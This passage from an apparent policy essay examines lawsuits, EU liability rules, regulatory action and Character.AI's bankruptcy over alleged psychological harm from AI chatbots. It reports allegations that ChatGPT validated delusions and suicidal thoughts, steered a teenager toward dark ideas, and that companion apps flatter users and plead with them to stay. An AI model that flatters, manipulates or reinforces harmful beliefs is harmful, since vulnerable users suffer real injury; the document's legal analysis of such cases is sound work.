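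The largest group of cases now concerns OpenAI. In February 2026, a California court brought twelve of them together under one judge. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' central claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 suits before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question was still whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, in which case strict product liability would not apply and the plaintiffs would have to prove negligence.

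Some of the cases depend on how the system changed. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) explains that the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, blame ChatGPT's behaviour after its upgrade to GPT-4o. An upgrade gives a court a date and two versions to compare, which slow harm usually lacks. The newest plaintiff, Charbel Habib, alleges a change that happened only within his son's conversations, so there is no second version to compare. Mathias, who was 15, had used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The suit claims that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and drew him into increasingly dark ideas. Habib told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

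The harm alleged in Paul Hebert's suit is the closest to what worries critics of one-off testing. Hebert, who founded a support group called the AI Recovery Collective, alleges psychological harm over several months of 2025 and claims that OpenAI did not respond to four notifications about suicide, according to Tech Observer. If he can prove that OpenAI received the notifications and did not respond, he may not need to show which conversation hurt him, because the company would have been warned on a known date and could have acted then.

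Research gives plaintiffs fairly good evidence that safer designs exist. De Freitas and colleagues found one companion app with no manipulative farewells, and some models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests were hundreds of times less likely than others to agree inappropriately. Linking a design to one person's injury is much harder. The clerk's claim would fail before reaching that question, because although he has lost sleep and may have lost a brother, he has no injury that a court would ordinarily compensate.

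### Speech, responsibility and other causes

Companies have argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In the Garcia case, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The companies' argument has some force, since few people would want a novelist or the makers of a sad film to face strict liability for someone's despair. It is weaker when the complaint concerns session-length targets or missing age checks, which express nothing.

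Another defence is that users are responsible for what they do with the system. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued over his death, OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Anthropic's data partly support this defence, because users whose view of reality became distorted had often sought out and built on what the chatbot told them. But a company that knows this happens would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

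The responsibility argument is also no defense against claims over harm to people who never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI has failed to halt the federal suit over the killings, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, and Adams's estate is suing separately in California. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The base-rate problem supports OpenAI here, since a company cannot call the police about eight million people a week, but it would not excuse ignoring a case that a human reviewer had already confirmed.

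The defence most likely to succeed is that something else caused the harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a plaintiff who had bipolar disorder before ChatGPT allegedly deepened his delusions. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* covers a dispute over whether jurors in lawsuits against social media companies should hear about alleged violence in teenagers' homes. The law does not require a sole cause, and a victim's existing fragility does not normally excuse the defendant, but a plaintiff still has to show that the chatbot made a real difference. This is difficult with adaptive systems because the people they harm most are often those with the most other problems that could explain the harm.

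### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

For products placed on the EU market after 9 December 2026, a new directive replaces the liability rules of 1985. Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, which settles for the EU the question that OpenAI is contesting in California. Developers are liable for defects in their software without proof that they were careless.

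The directive also requires courts, when judging whether a product is defective, to consider the effect of its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence no longer works if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

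This rule seems to suit adaptive systems better than any other in the compliance regime. A court can apply it without comparing the system to an assessed version, and it applies whether the change came from training, a new system prompt or, on a natural reading, the user's own notes. It leaves the provider to predict how the system will change, and to pay if that prediction is wrong.

People who sue must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and training records, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both once the claimant shows that they are likely, though the company may rebut the presumption. These rules would help the divorced man with the pleading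 companion, but he would still have to show that the pleas were a likely cause of the damage, and the company could try to rebut this by pointing to his divorce.

Compensation covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. This partly meets the requests of BEUC and the Sciences Po clinic, but it excludes loneliness, a lost friendship and most of what researchers mean by dependence. The time limit suits gradual harm, because claims for personal injury that is slow to appear can be brought for up to 25 years.

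Providers will have defences. The directive does not treat information as a product, and in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable as a manufacturer for a health column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A provider could compare its chatbot's advice to that column, but the claimant could reply that the claim concerns how the software chooses its words for a particular user, which no newspaper does. Providers can also plead that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, but each published trial on warmth or sycophancy makes that harder to argue.

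It is also unclear when a constantly updated assistant counts as placed on the market. If the clerk's assistant first went on sale in 2024, the 1985 rules may still apply until a substantial modification makes it a new product. According to the preamble, continuous learning can count as such a modification. Damages claims may therefore bring the dispute over when a changed system becomes a new one to court before any regulator resolves it.

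### Fines, inquiries and state lawsuits

Regulators have mostly avoided having to prove dependence. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million for processing users' data without a legal basis, explaining the processing poorly and having no effective age check. Inspectors could establish all of this by reading documents and opening an account. A companion app could correct all of these failings and still plead with its users to stay.

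The US Federal Trade Commission asked more relevant questions in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they measure their chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. Companies must answer such an order, although it doesn't accuse them of breaking the law. The FTC can use it to obtain internal research that outside scientists would never see.

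Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The suits cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to build dependency. This focus on safety claims is shrewd because a state can compare what a company told parents with what it knew, without having to prove what a conversation did to any one child. But a provider that promised less would be harder to sue on this ground, even if its product were worse.

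These cases also give companies a reason not to monitor how their products affect users. OpenAI's estimate of 1.2 million emotionally reliant users informs the public, but a plaintiff could also use it to show that the company knew of the risk. A provider that had never made such an estimate could claim it did not know. Companies may therefore monitor less unless regulators require them to, which would remove this legal advantage.

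### When the provider fails

Character.AI's bankruptcy illustrates the risk to claims when a provider runs out of money. The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million to license the company's intellectual property. Character.AI put its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026).

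A bankruptcy filing pauses most lawsuits against the company, though regulators can usually continue theirs. The court notice reproduced in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) describes a proposed sale of the assets "free and clear" of claims to the fullest extent the law allows. The buyer would get the software, and people with claims over past harm would seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside other creditors. In early December Character.AI announced that a bidder had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. With Disney's $20 million added, the total would barely reach the lower end of the estimated liabilities.

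Users' conversations are among the company's assets. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that two days after the filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". Forty-two attorneys general later objected to a sale of users' chats. Under the deal announced in December, the service keeps running and the buyer gets adults' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s. This protects children's privacy but raises the question of who will keep those records for as long as an injured child might need them as evidence.

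Injured users can seek compensation from companies other than the chatbot's operator. Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence to Character.AI's technology in 2024, and Judge Conway's ruling in the Garcia case suggests that such a partner may be liable for a chatbot it did not run. The EU's directive similarly makes the supplier of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer, and that supplier could be the company whose model runs inside a companion app. The directive also allows, but does not require, member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies.

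People whose harm has not yet appeared are in the weakest position, since they cannot file a claim for an illness they do not know they have. In the asbestos bankruptcies, where workers fell ill decades after exposure, American courts appointed a representative for future victims and set money aside in a trust. A lonely user who becomes ill three years after his AI companion was sold to another company has no such protection. Compulsory insurance would cover him if the policy paid for harm that began while the original company was in business. Insurers would also charge more for riskier designs, although they would first need to know roughly how often these systems make people ill.
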